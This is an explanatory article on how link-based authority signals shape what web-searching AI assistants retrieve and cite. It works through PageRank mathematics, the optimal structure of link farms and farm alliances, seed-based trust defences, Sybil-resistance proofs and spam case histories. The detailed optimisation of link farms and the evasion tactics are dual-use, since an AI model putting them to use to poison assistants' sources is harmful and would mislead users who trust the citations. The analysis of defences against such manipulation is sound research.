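# Link-based authority signals and the manipulation of AI assistants that search the web

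## How links, citations and mentions influence an AI answer

A retrieval-augmented assistant is an AI system that fetches documents, usually by web search, and writes its answer from them. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity work this way for at least some questions, and they usually show links to pages behind the answer. Those links are assistant citations, which are different from citations between scholarly papers. Because anyone can publish on the web, these assistants, like search engines before them, have to distinguish pages that deserve trust from pages that merely match the words of the question.

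Search engines have long relied partly on authority signals, which treat references from other pages or papers as evidence that a source deserves trust. These references can be links, scholarly citations or plain mentions of a name, and people can manufacture all of them. A content farm (an operation that mass-produces pages to attract search engines, AI systems or advertising rather than to inform readers) can produce links and mentions along with the pages. A separate problem is that a critic who links to a page to condemn it may still raise its score.

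*Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011), a survey of how people manipulate search engines, says that ranking usually combines a page's relevance to the query with its authority, which doesn't depend on the query. A language model can roughly judge relevance by reading the page. Authority is harder to judge that way, so it matters a lot how the search engine ranks pages before the model reads them.

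### One question, from crawl to citation

Google's guide for website owners gives the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Well before the question is asked, a crawler, a program that fetches pages and follows their links, collects pages about lawns along with pages on other subjects. An indexing system then stores them so that a search engine can look them up quickly.

The assistant either searches or answers from what the model learned in training. If it searches, it often rewrites the question first. Google describes a technique called query fan-out, in which the model generates several related queries at once, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The search engine retrieves and ranks candidate pages for each query. A component called a reranker may then reorder them before the model reads them. The model receives text from the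 top few pages, writes an answer and cites some of those pages.

In its remedies opinion in the government's antitrust case against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) collected testimony on this process, which the industry calls "grounding". Apple's Eddy Cue testified that the index returns roughly the ten hits a person would have seen, and the language model reads them.

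*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes the same chain in symbols. The engine decides whether to search (*A*, equal to 0 or 1). It retrieves a set of documents *R*, puts them in an order π(*R*), and produces an answer *Y* with citations *C* from the first *k* documents in that order. A page in place *k* + 1 therefore has no effect on that answer.

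### The signals themselves

The simplest authority signal is the in-link count, the number of other pages that link to a page. PageRank refines it by giving more weight to links from pages that themselves score well. A page's PageRank is the chance of finding there a surfer who follows random links and sometimes jumps to a random page:

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{u \to v}\frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

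Here *N* is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page *u* that links to *v*, and *L*(*u*) is the number of links leaving *u*. The chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping is *d*, usually set to 0.85.

Suppose the whole web consists of four pages about lawns. A links to B and C, B links to C, C links to A, and D links to C. Nobody links to D, so D has only the jump term, 0.15/4 = 0.0375. The other scores depend on each other:

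- A = 0.0375 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.0375 + 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.0375 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B + D)

Solving these together gives the PageRank column below.

| Page | Links to | In-links | PageRank | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 1 | 0.373 | 2.00 |
| B | C | 1 | 0.196 | 1.83 |
| C | A | 3 | 0.394 | 3.00 |
| D | C | 0 | 0.038 | 0 |

A and B have one in-link each, but A scores nearly twice as high. A's link comes from C, the top-scoring page, which links nowhere else, so A receives all the score C passes on. B receives only half of what A passes on. Even D, which has no in-links, passes about 0.032 to C. Link farms, which are sets of pages built to link to a target, exploit this. Castillo and Davison cite an early study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 had reached their positions through link manipulation.

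Harmonic centrality measures closeness instead. For each other page, count the clicks needed to get from there to the target, take one divided by that number, and add up the results. B is one click from A, two from C and three from D, so it scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83. (Descriptions of the measure sometimes reverse the direction and count how quickly a site can reach others. That version would make a poor authority signal, since any site can link outwards as much as it likes.)

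A scholarly citation count is the number of papers that cite a given paper. Academic search tools can rank papers by this count, much as web search engines rank pages by links. A co-occurrence signal is evidence from how often a name appears near a topic or other names, with or without a link. For example, forty forum threads about weeds that mention the same herbicide produce a co-occurrence signal, no matter who wrote them.

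### Links decide what the crawler fetches

No crawler fetches everything it finds. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose free web archive has been used to train many language models, was capturing about three billion pages in an average monthly crawl by early 2023, and those pages linked to more than 25 billion different addresses. Nagel (2023), an engineer there, explained in the slides *Common Crawl* how the crawler chooses what to fetch. Its first version, which ran until 2012, calculated PageRank. Since 2017 the team has used harmonic centrality, which it computes for whole domains from three monthly crawls and uses to guide the next three.

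The ranking determines how many addresses each domain can have in a crawl. In 2022 the limit was 35 million for a top domain and 1,000 for a domain below rank 64 million or one the crawler had never seen, with a logarithmic scale in between. In *URL seeds*, Allison (2024) asked on Common Crawl's mailing list how the crawl gets its starting addresses. The same engineer replied that the approach had not changed apart from minor adjustments to weights and thresholds.

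According to Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*, harmonic centrality is preferable to PageRank because artificial link patterns affect it less. That is probably true for the densely interlinked pages that link farms tend to build. But under the formula, every new domain that links directly to a target adds a full point to its score, so the protection depends on fake domains costing money, and spammers buy them in bulk. In October 2017, the crawler fetched 56 million pages from a spam cluster of 70,000 domains. Those pages made up 1.5% of that crawl, not counting the 320,000 domains that the cluster linked to. The engineers responded with a cap on subdomains and a rule of thumb that low-ranking domains with too many subdomains or outgoing links are suspect.

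Links also help determine how often Google recrawls a page. The antitrust court found that quality and popularity signals influence this frequency, and links contribute to at least the quality signals. Google's index is therefore likely to hold a fresher version of a well-linked lawn page than of an obscure one.

Link authority can also affect training through the crawl. Google pre-trains Gemini on text from the same repository that its search crawler fills. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking*, writing for Common Crawl, cites a Mozilla Foundation count in which 64% of 47 language models used filtered Common Crawl data. Marketers argue from this that central domains get more pages into the crawl and so supply more training text, which helps a model learn more about the source and perhaps recommend it more. Burns treats that last step as an open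 question, and the earlier steps are also less certain than they seem, because most crawled pages never reach a model. An expert told the antitrust court that filtering had reduced one corpus to 0.14% of its original size. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *CRAW4LLM*, also note that most crawled pages go unused, and propose that crawlers prioritize pages by their estimated influence in pretraining.

Mentions reach the model more directly, because training text is full of names next to topics. The court accepted expert testimony that language models answer reasonably well about things that appear often in their training text and have difficulty with lesser-known ones. A model can therefore probably name a frequently mentioned herbicide unprompted. The testimony does not establish whether repetition also makes a model treat a source as reliable.

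### What Google's ranking does with links

The best evidence on link signals in a commercial search engine concerns Google, and much of it is public only because of the lawsuit. In its guide to ranking systems, Google confirms that PageRank has "evolved a lot" since the company's launch and remains part of core ranking. Google also says that site-wide signals help determine how individual pages rank, though good ones do not guarantee that everything on a site ranks well.

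Notes of two calls between Google engineers and the company's expert witness give more detail. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak explained that Google uses over 100 raw signals and builds its top-level signals from weighted sums of their logarithms. If a link count were treated this way, going from 10 links to 100 would help as much as going from 100 to 1,000. PageRank remains one of the factors behind page quality. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak* reports Nayak's earlier testimony that PageRank signals are among those used to cut tens of thousands of candidate documents to a few hundred, and a page removed at this stage never reaches a summary.

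The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) records Kim describing PageRank as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source". The textbook formula contains no such source. His description sounds closer to seed-based trust, in which authority starts from a hand-checked set of sites and spreads along links. If so, a thousand worthless pages linking to one another should gain little until a trusted site links to one of them. The notes give no formula, so this interpretation rests on one sentence.

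Google also uses links to judge relevance. Kim listed three fundamental signals for how well a page fits a query: anchors (the links that point to it), the words in its body, and clicks. Kim called quality largely static and largely a property of the site rather than the query. That amounts to host-level authority, trust given to a whole website, which benefits anyone who can publish on it.

Both engineers seem to have brought up content farms without much prompting. Nayak recalled that an anchor signal had measured a page's quality partly by how many documents linked to it, and that advertisers built large sites of useless content to collect search traffic until Google developed new signals. Kim remembered farms paying students 50 cents an article around the time Google set up its page quality team. He added that people still complain about quality and that AI makes the problem worse.

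How much weight these signals carry today is unknown. The details are redacted in the published exhibits. In one question to Google's expert at the hearing, the questioner assumed that most of the quality signal comes from the page itself. A popularity signal appears to use Chrome visits and the number of anchors, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found too little evidence in the record to say more.

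### What reaches the model

Google's AI products do not all use the same retrieval system. According to Google, its core ranking and quality systems underlie both AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary results, and AI Mode, the conversational version of Search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* cites a Google employee as saying that AI Overviews use the older retrieval and ranking systems, while AI Mode has newer infrastructure that still draws on search. It is fair to conclude that links matter for both products, since they affect the underlying ranking.

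It is less clear how links affect answers in the Gemini app. The app grounds its answers through FastSearch, which is quicker than full Search but retrieves fewer documents and, the court found, gives lower-quality results. FastSearch relies on RankEmbed, which Nayak described as a dual encoder. One model turns the query into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each document. The engine then ranks documents by dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching entries in the two lists and adding the results. Real systems use hundreds of numbers per list, but in an example with two, a page at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 for a query at (0.6, 0.8), and a page at (1, 0) scores 0.6. If the numbers come from text alone, new links to a page do not change its score.

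Ordinary embedding retrieval does not use the link graph. Links may still have some influence on RankEmbed, because the notes in the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit mention unspecified "other signals" alongside meaning. Google also trained RankEmbed on search data, which could reflect some of the search engine's preference for well-linked pages. There are no figures for either possibility.

The language model typically gets passages of text, perhaps with a title and an address, but no list of who links to the page. It may recognize a famous site's name from training. Otherwise, link authority has its effect before the model starts reading, by helping to determine which pages are in the index, which survive the ranking and in what order they arrive. Martinez finds that topical relevance and position in the context are the most reproducible influences on whether an assistant uses a source,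 so a page that reaches the top because of its links may also be more likely to be used in the answer.

Mentions work differently because they are text that the model can read. Google tells website owners that "inauthentic" mentions are not as helpful as they might seem, because its AI features depend on core ranking and spam filters. Google is describing its defenses here and does not claim that such mentions have no effect.

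### ChatGPT and the other assistants

OpenAI discloses much less. Its *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may search automatically, rewrites questions into targeted queries for outside search providers, and ranks results by "multiple factors", but it names no link signal. At the antitrust hearing, an OpenAI executive testified that quality problems with outside providers had led the company to build its own index, which it aimed to use to answer 80% of queries. Google had declined a request to supply results. According to Microsoft's *Grounding at scale*, Microsoft's grounding infrastructure powers both ChatGPT and Copilot.

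The remaining evidence comes from reverse engineering by firms with a commercial interest. Peec's *ChatGPT built its own search index* documents that ChatGPT's servers labeled each search result with its origin from May 21 to July 21, 2026. One label, "labrador", marked OpenAI's own index, and the others marked services that scrape search engines. Search Engine Land's breakdown by account type shows that with the "Think" option on a free account, 74.7% of results came from labrador and 3.1% from ordinary scraped Google results. The shares were nearly reversed for "Thinking" on paid accounts, where 75.3% came from scraped Google results. Resoneo (2026), a French search consultancy, also puts Google's share in thinking mode at three quarters. Search Engine Journal notes that Resoneo's analysis covered 1,249 answers and that the firm sells optimization advice.

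A Peec employee picked a website with no search traffic and asked only ChatGPT about it on chosen days. Google's dashboard for site owners showed a spike on those days, which is decent evidence that ChatGPT still sends queries to Google in some form. Google's link signals can therefore reach a ChatGPT answer indirectly, probably more for paying users than for free ones. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown what labrador does with links.

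For the other assistants, the court record mostly shows which companies supply search results to which. Copilot grounds some queries in Bing and, according to a deposition, relies heavily on Bing's ranking. Google provides Meta with a search interface for grounding. Perplexity's witness told the court that it finds "high-quality sources", retrieves snippets and ranks them, a description that doesn't specify what counts as high quality.

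### The chance of being cited

The stages combine into a simple identity. Provided that an assistant cites only pages it has just retrieved,

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{search runs}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{search runs}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds however the engine works. But the terms have to describe the same questions on the same assistant, so multiplying a search rate from one study by a citation rate from another can give a meaningless result.

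If an assistant searches the web to answer half of all questions about lawns, retrieves a certain page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page 40% of the times it retrieves it, the page's chance of being cited is 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 2%. MediaPost reports figures from Semrush, a marketing software company, in which the share of ChatGPT sessions with search ranged from 15% to 66.3% over the study period. Across that range of search rates, the page's chance would vary from 0.6% to about 2.7%, with no change to the page or to anyone's links.

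If a link farm doubles the page's chance of retrieval from 10% to 20%, the total also doubles, from 2% to 4%, even though the model reads the same text. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing or placing content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or repeat it. It often aims to raise the citation rate instead. A rewrite that lifts the citation rate from 40% to 60% would bring the total to 3%. But Martinez reports that rewrites aimed at citation can hurt retrieval. If this one also cuts retrieval from 10% to 6%, the total falls to 1.8%, slightly below the original 2%.

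## What mathematics shows about link farms

A few lines of algebra show how much a link farm can raise a page's PageRank score. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) works this out for a spammer who wants to promote one target page and controls *k* other pages that exist only to raise the target's score. The spammer may also have obtained some links from other people's pages.

### The score of a farmed page

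In the best arrangement, all *k* farm pages link to the target and to nothing else, and the target links back to them. Let *c* be the damping factor (the *d* of the earlier PageRank formula), *N* the number of pages on the web, and *L* the score that reaches the target through outside links. Let *T* be the target's score and *B* the score of each farm page. A farm page receives its share of the random jumps plus one *k*th of what the target passes on:

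$$B = \frac{1-c}{N} + \frac{cT}{k}$$

The target receives its own share of the jumps, the outside score, and everything the farm pages pass on:

$$T = \frac{1-c}{N} + L + ckB$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives *T* = *L* + (1 − *c*)(*ck* + 1)/*N* + *c*²*T*, and therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-c^2}\left[L + \frac{(1-c)(ck+1)}{N}\right]$$

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's theorem has *cλ* in place of *L*. Their *λ*, which they call leakage, is the score that outside pages send before damping. *L* is that score after damping, so the two formulas are the same.

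With *c* = 0.85, a farm of 1,000 pages and no outside links, the bracket is 0.15 × 851/*N* = 127.65/*N*, and dividing by 0.2775 gives 460/*N*. The average page scores 1/*N* (provided every page has at least one outgoing link), so the target scores about 460 times the average. If the target did not link back to the farm, the *c*²*T* term would vanish and the target would score only about 128 times the average.

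The links back matter because they return the surfer to the target two clicks later with probability *c*², or 0.7225. Each arrival therefore produces 1/(1 − 0.7225), or 3.6, visits on average. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) likewise puts the gain at a factor of 3 to 4 for typical settings, and a single accomplice page is enough to achieve it.

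The rest of the score comes from random jumps. When the surfer jumps to a farm page, only another jump can take them out of the farm, because none of its links lead outside. Each page the spammer creates therefore adds exactly one average page's score. Together, the target and its 1,000 farm pages have 1,001 times the average page's score, and the target alone has 460 times the average.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that no other arrangement of the same pages does better. Links among the farm pages lower the target's score, as do links from the target to the rest of the web, and any links from outside the farm should point at the target. Each additional page adds *c*/(1 + *c*), or 0.46, times the average page's score to the target, whether it is the tenth page or the ten-thousandth, so only the cost of domains, hosting and labor limits the farm's size.

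A link from outside the farm can raise a page's score as much as many farm pages can. Suppose an outside page scores 1,000 times the average and has 50 outgoing links. Each link delivers 0.85 × 1,000/50, or 17 times the average score, and the loop inside the farm raises that to 61 times. The spammer would need about 133 more farm pages to get the same increase.

### Alliances of farms

Spammers who already own farms can gain by joining them, but the gain depends on how they link the farms. If every page in two farms links to both targets, each target gets the average of the two original scores. Two farms of 1,000 pages each would therefore gain nothing, and a large farm's target would lose some of its score to a small farm's target.

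It is better for the two targets to link only to each other and to drop their links back to the farm pages. If the second farm has *m* pages, the first target then scores

$$\frac{ck + c^2m}{(1+c)N} + \frac{1}{N}$$

With 1,000 pages in each farm, the alliance raises each target's score from 460 to 851 times the average page's score. The two farms' combined score stays at 2,002 times the average, so the targets' gains come from the farm pages. The combined score of the 1,000 pages in each farm falls from 541 to 150 times the average, the minimum that random jumps give them.

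Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina go on to an example with ten farms, the smallest with 1,000 pages and the largest with 10,000. The targets can form a ring, in which each links to the next, or every target can link to every other. Their formulas give these scores, in multiples of the average:

| Farm | Alone | In a ring | All targets linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (1,000 pages) | 460 | 3,584 | 4,152 |
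| Largest (10,000 pages) | 4,595 | 4,322 | 5,200 |

The smallest farm gains a great deal from either alliance. The largest farm loses about 6% in the ring because it passes more score to the others than it gets back, so its owner would do better to leave or to charge the other members. When all the targets link to one another, every farm gains, though the largest gains least. Adding a new farm then raises every member's score only if the new farm is at least slightly larger than the current average.

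Search engines cannot catch all cooperating link farms by looking only for rings. Four farms of 100 pages each can link their target pages in 1,606 ways that all produce the highest possible total score. Depending on the pattern, a single target can score from 32 to 165 times the average, so the farms can divide the total largely as they choose.

### Restricting the jumps to trusted pages

Since a farm's own score all comes from random jumps, a search engine can cut it off by changing where the surfer lands. Suppose that the surfer jumps only to a set of hand-checked pages, the seeds. Fercoq (2012), in *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection*, describes TrustRank, the best-known version of this idea, as PageRank with exactly that change. A farm page then receives only what the target passes to it, so *B* = *cT*/*k*. The target's equation shrinks to *T* = *L* + *c*²*T*, which gives

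$$T = \frac{L}{1-c^2}$$

The number of farm pages has dropped out of the formula. A farm of a million pages does no better than one accomplice page, and if nothing leaks in from the trusted region, both score zero. Alliances do not help, because ten farms that no trail of links connects to a seed have nothing to share. (*L* also changes its meaning slightly. The outside pages' scores now come from the seeds too, so a link from a page that the seeds do not reach is worthless.)

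If something does leak in, the farm can multiply it on any single page by at most 1/(1 − *c*²), or about 3.6. This limit assumes that a page's links to itself do not count, so the surfer needs at least two clicks to return. The farm as a whole can hold up to *L*/(1 − *c*), or 6.7 times the leak.

Making more pages therefore no longer helps the spammer, who has to obtain outside links instead. To get back to 460 times the average score, the spammer in the example needs leakage of 128 times the average score. That would take eight links like the one described above, each from a page that scores 1,000 times the average under the new ranking. The spammer could buy such links, plant them or break into sites to add them.

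Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018) turn this into a general guarantee in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*. In their model, the spammer can create pages for free and pay to take over any existing page that isn't trusted. Suppose a page has score *x* before the spammer takes it over. The surfer arrives there at a rate of roughly *x* and at worst stays on the spammer's pages until the next jump. The chance of a jump at each step is *ε* = 1 − *c*, so this takes 1/*ε* steps on average. The spammer's pages can therefore hold a total score of at most *x*/*ε*, or 6.7 times the captured page's original score.

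They define spam resistance as the highest ratio of cost to score that the search engine can force on a spammer, with both measured as fractions of a total. With a single trusted page as the seed, PageRank has a resistance of at least *ε*. At *ε* = 0.15, a spammer who wants 10% of all the score on the web must capture pages that account for at least 1.5% of the total cost.

That figure depends on the search engine making the right pages expensive, by watching them closely and dropping them from the index if a spammer seems to have taken them over. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, stresses that high resistance means spammers can be made to pay, not that they always will. It also points out that the danger is greatest for pages that a seed links to, which can be very valuable to a spammer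 even if they are otherwise obscure. With one seed that has five outgoing links, each of the five pages gets at least 0.85 × 0.15/5, or 2.55%, of the web's total score, and capturing one of them could yield up to 17%.

Concentrating so much score around one seed also produces a bad ranking, and honest pages the seed does not reach score zero. Farach-Colton and colleagues propose computing a separate ranking from each of several seeds, taking the lowest score each page receives, and rescaling the results. A page that does well only because it is near one seed then loses that advantage. The researchers report that Google used this variant. That would fit Google engineer HJ Kim's description of PageRank as a distance from a known good source, though neither account establishes what Google runs today.

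They prove that this method ranks accurately and resists spam, but the proofs hold only if the surfer jumps much less often than usual. How much less depends on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of clicks after which the surfer's starting page no longer matters. On a web of a billion pages, even a mixing time of one click would require a jump probability of about 0.01 or less, far below the standard 0.15. Rarer jumps also make farms more effective. Under ordinary seed-restricted PageRank, a farm multiplies the score that leaks into it by about 50 when the jump probability is 0.01, compared with 3.6 when it is 0.15. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that a method can in principle be both accurate and spam-resistant than that a search engine with ordinary settings is both.

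### Why a formula cannot do without trusted pages

Choosing seeds takes judgment and gives whoever chooses them a lot of influence over everyone's ranking. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that a more attractive alternative, a formula that needs only the links, cannot fully resist a Sybil attack, in which someone gains influence by creating many identities, such as pages or sites.

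Their theorem concerns symmetric reputation functions, in which a page's score depends only on its position in the network. The only symmetric functions that resist Sybil attacks are trivial ones, such as one that gives every page the same score.

The reason is that an attacker can copy the entire network. Suppose the web has a million pages, with an encyclopedia ranked first, and the attacker owns one obscure page. The attacker creates a million new pages that link to each other in the same pattern as the originals. The fake encyclopedia now has the same position among the copies as the real one has among the originals, so a symmetric function has to score them equally. The attacker now owns a page tied for first place, even though nobody else has linked to any of the new pages.

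Farach-Colton and colleagues use the same trick to show that any ranking that ignores which pages are trusted has zero spam resistance. If there are two identical webs, one of them made by a spammer, at least one must receive at least half of the total score, and the links don't show which one is the spammer's. This applies to PageRank with jumps to any page and to harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl uses to decide what to fetch, because both depend only on the pattern of links.

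This theorem shows that an attack exists when identities are free, but not that the attack is cheap. Copying the whole web would be extremely expensive, and 1,000 pages yield only the 460 average scores calculated above. Hopcroft and Sheldon consider Cheng and Friedman's standard very strong because it forbids any improvement in rank, and they try to limit the damage instead.

Hopcroft and Sheldon propose scoring a page by the chance that the surfer reaches it before the first random jump. A page's own links cannot affect that chance, because the surfer must reach the page before following them. This removes the 3.6-fold gain from linking back, so the 1,000-page farm would fall from 460 to the equivalent of 128 average scores. They also prove that a page cannot overtake another with at least twice its reputation just by rearranging its own links. But if the surfer can still jump anywhere,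 an attacker with enough Sybil pages can collect nearly all the jumps and drive every other page's reputation toward zero. They note that versions with trusted seeds are immune to this attack.

Trusted seeds make the function asymmetric because trust now spreads from particular pages. The copying attack fails because the real encyclopedia has a path of links from a seed and the fake one does not. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which asymmetric functions based on paths or flows are Sybilproof. For example, a flow-based function could treat links as pipes and score each page by how much water could reach it from the seed. If the attacker's pages connect to the rest of the web through three pipes that carry two liters a second each, none of those pages can score above six, however many pages the attacker adds.

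Asymmetry alone is not enough. Seed-restricted PageRank is asymmetric but fails the strict standard, because one accomplice page can still multiply a target's score by a factor of at most 3.6. More broadly, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that no reputation system can be generalizable, trustless and Sybil resistant at the same time. Their claim is unproven and aimed at blockchain applications, so it carries less weight than Cheng and Friedman's theorem.

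### Raw counts are easier to inflate

Plain counts of links, citations or mentions are also symmetric functions, and they are easier to inflate than PageRank because each fake source adds one to the count.

For a single target, PageRank with unrestricted jumps is not obviously much better than counting links, since its score also grows linearly with the number of farm pages. Its advantage is clearer when a spammer has many targets, because PageRank divides a page's score among its outgoing links. Under a simple count, one fake page can link to 100 targets and add a full link to each. Likewise, a fake paper can cite 100 real ones, and a fake review can name 100 products.

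| Signal | 1,000 fake pages, one target | The same pages, 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count of links, citations or mentions | 1,000 more | 1,000 more for each |
| PageRank, jumps to any page | 460 average scores | 9.5 average scores each |
| PageRank, jumps to seeds, no outside links | 0 | 0 |

The 9.5 comes from the formula for alliances. Together, 100 targets that link only among themselves can hold 0.85 × 1,000 + 100, or 950, average scores, which is 9.5 each. PageRank limits the total score a spammer can divide among targets, while a raw count of links does not. A farm that sells its services to many customers therefore benefits most from a raw count.

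Taking the logarithm of a page's link count, as Google does with many of its signals, makes it hard to push a famous page higher with fake links, but an obscure page can still gain a lot. If a page has 10 genuine links, adding 1,000 fake ones raises the base-10 logarithm of its count by about 2. If it has 10,000 genuine links, the same addition raises the logarithm by only about 0.04.

Seeds can also protect counts. A search tool could count citations only from journals on a vetted list, or mentions only on vetted sites. Fake sources outside the list would then add nothing, and an attacker would have to get onto the list or get a listed source to refer to the target. The count would still rise by one for each listed source the attacker corrupted, so the protection would depend on how carefully someone maintained the list.

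### What the proofs leave out

The formulas assume that the search engine has crawled and indexed every farm page and failed to recognize any of them as spam. In practice, the most efficient farms are also the most conspicuous. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe work by Fetterly and colleagues, who looked for groups of pages with exactly the same number of links. When far more pages shared a number than the usual distribution predicts, the vast majority of those pages were spam.

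Another method compares a page's ordinary PageRank with its score when jumps go only to pages known to be good. The share of the score that disappears is the page's relative spam mass. The 1,000-page farm with no outside links has a spam mass of 100%. If it obtains one link that delivers 17 times the average score, the target's score rises to 521 times the average. Restricting jumps to good pages reduces that to 61, so the target's spam mass is still 88%. In a test on the AltaVista search engine's full index from August 2003, the method flagged 25,000 of 31 million sites, and about 95% of those were targets of very large farms. That precision is high, but it does not show how many farms the method missed.

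Spammers can respond by making their farms irregular, which may weaken them only slightly. In one example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, three pages arranged less obviously boost the target page as much as 2.7 ordinary farm pages would, a loss of only 10%. Spammers can also stop building farms and instead leave links in comments on other people's blogs, which raises *L* in the formula rather than *k*. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel, in AIRWeb's *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005), considered these comment links a harder problem than link farms, which they thought were fairly easy to identify from their structure.

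The proofs also don't account for content. The copying argument applies to a ranking based only on links, whereas a real search engine would detect that a million new pages duplicated old ones, that their domains were a week old, and that nobody visited them. By the same reasoning, such clues help only if they are hard to fake. Text that differs from the original is much easier to produce now than in 2005, because a language model can rewrite a million pages. Years of history and real visitors are probably still harder to fake.

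Finally, none of these theorems covers a search engine that combines many signals. Google uses more than 100, according to its engineer Pandu Nayak. A page with 460 times the average link score may not be retrieved if its text does not fit the query or if its competitors score thousands of times the average. The same score may be enough in a data void, a query for which little or no reliable content exists. Estimating the chance of retrieval from a link score would require knowing how each company weights its signals, and the companies do not publish those weights.

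## Case records of hostile links in web search

In the PageRank formula, a link adds to the score of the page it points to, even if the link is hostile. A hostile link can be a critic's link that raises the score of the page being criticized, a link planted on someone else's site, or a spam link pointed at a rival to get the rival penalized. The records of such links are mostly Google's announcements, checks by trade journalists and complaints from site owners. These records are better evidence of what people did than of what effect it had.

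### DecorMyEyes and links from critics

In November 2010, the New York Times published an article about DecorMyEyes, an online eyewear shop whose owner, Vitaly Borker, abused customers who complained. Language Log's *"Utterly noxious retail" as Search Engine Optimization* (2010) quotes a message Borker had posted on the complaint site Get Satisfaction two years earlier: "My goal is NEGATIVE advertisement." Borker believed that online discussion of the shop, even when furious, raised its position in Google's results. That is plausible under PageRank, which ignores the text around a link.

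Google's Amit Singhal disagreed, writing in *Being bad to your customers is bad for business* (2010) that links from complaint sites weren't really why the shop ranked. Many of those sites labeled their links "nofollow", a request that search engines give the links no weight. Some of the shop's most reputable links came from news sites, including Bloomberg and the New York Times itself.

Google had an interest in that answer, but journalists who examined the links mostly agreed. Search Engine Land's *No, You Can’t Rank Well Just By Cultivating Terrible Reviews* counted more than 14,000 links to the shop. Many came from auto-generated spam pages, and others looked like paid links in the sidebars of unrelated sites. A New York Times football blog had linked to the shop's page for a model of Versace sunglasses, and the shop ranked well for that model. Most of the complaint sites used nofollow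 or named the shop without linking to it.

In Search Engine Land's *Google's "Gold Standard" Search Results Take Big Hit*, Danny Sullivan asked whether complaints had helped the site's ranking and at first answered "maybe." He later found one page on Get Satisfaction and another on Reseller Ratings that passed credit, and noted that sites copying complaints may drop the nofollow label. The complaints therefore probably contributed something, but less than the spam and news links. This judgment is based only on the list of links, because nobody removed a group of them to see whether the ranking changed.

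Google conceded in its reply that critical coverage can produce valuable links. The Bloomberg article described a lawsuit against the company behind the shop in a neutral tone, so sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative, would not have caught it. Google also argued that demoting whatever people criticize would make many elected officials hard to find. The problem has continued, with reputable sites also linking to the pro-Russian Pravda network.

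Within days of the article, Google introduced an algorithm that it said detected DecorMyEyes and hundreds of other merchants who treated customers very badly. Google kept the algorithm's signals secret so that merchants could not evade them, but this also prevented outsiders from checking which merchants it demoted and why.

The timing is also unclear. A Language Log post reported that searches for several eyewear brands on November 28, before Google announced the fix, did not show the shop in the first few pages of results on Google, Bing or Yahoo. The post suggested that the problem had ended earlier. But Sullivan, writing at about the same time, still found the shop on Google's first page for one brand and near the top of Bing for another.

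Federal authorities arrested Borker on December 6, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Operator of Luxury Eyewear Website With Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2010). *DecorMyEyes Merchant Vitaly Borker Sentenced To Four Years In Federal Prison* (Search Engine Land) calls Borker's claim about rankings inaccurate.

### Links planted on other people's sites

When a spammer plants a link on an established site, the link passes some of that site's score to the spammer's page. This matters most when the search engine calculates scores starting from a set of trusted sites, because link farms are then useless on their own. Blog comments were an easy target in the early 2000s because anyone could post them and software could post them in bulk.

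Google announced in *Preventing comment spam* (2005) that it would give no ranking credit to links with the attribute rel="nofollow". Blog software would automatically add the attribute to any link visitors posted. A comment advertising discount pharmaceuticals would still appear with a clickable link, but the link would not help the pharmacy's ranking. Yahoo and MSN Search supported the plan, as did WordPress, LiveJournal and other blogging services.

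Nofollow removes the reward for a planted link without punishing anyone, so an attacker can't use it to get a rival penalized. But it did not stop the spam. Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, was optimistic but passed on another blogger's prediction that spammers would keep posting everywhere in the hope of finding an undefended site. That makes sense, because posting one more automated comment takes almost no effort. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) reported that Google had turned off comments on its own blog.

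Honest commenters also lost credit for their links. As a compromise, the blogger Distler (2005) tried applying nofollow to the link on a commenter's name but not to links in the comment itself. Distler later exempted people who signed their comments cryptographically. Google now likewise says that sites might remove the label from links by contributors who have proved trustworthy.

Google also lost information by ignoring nofollow links, because the words in a link help describe the page it points to, and looking at all links makes unnatural patterns easier to find. Google (2019) gave these reasons when it changed nofollow from an instruction to a hint, immediately for ranking and from March 2020 for crawling and indexing. It also introduced the labels "ugc", for user-generated content, and "sponsored", for paid links. Google said it would generally continue to leave labeled comment links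 out of ranking, but a critic who uses nofollow can no longer be certain that the link gives its target no credit.

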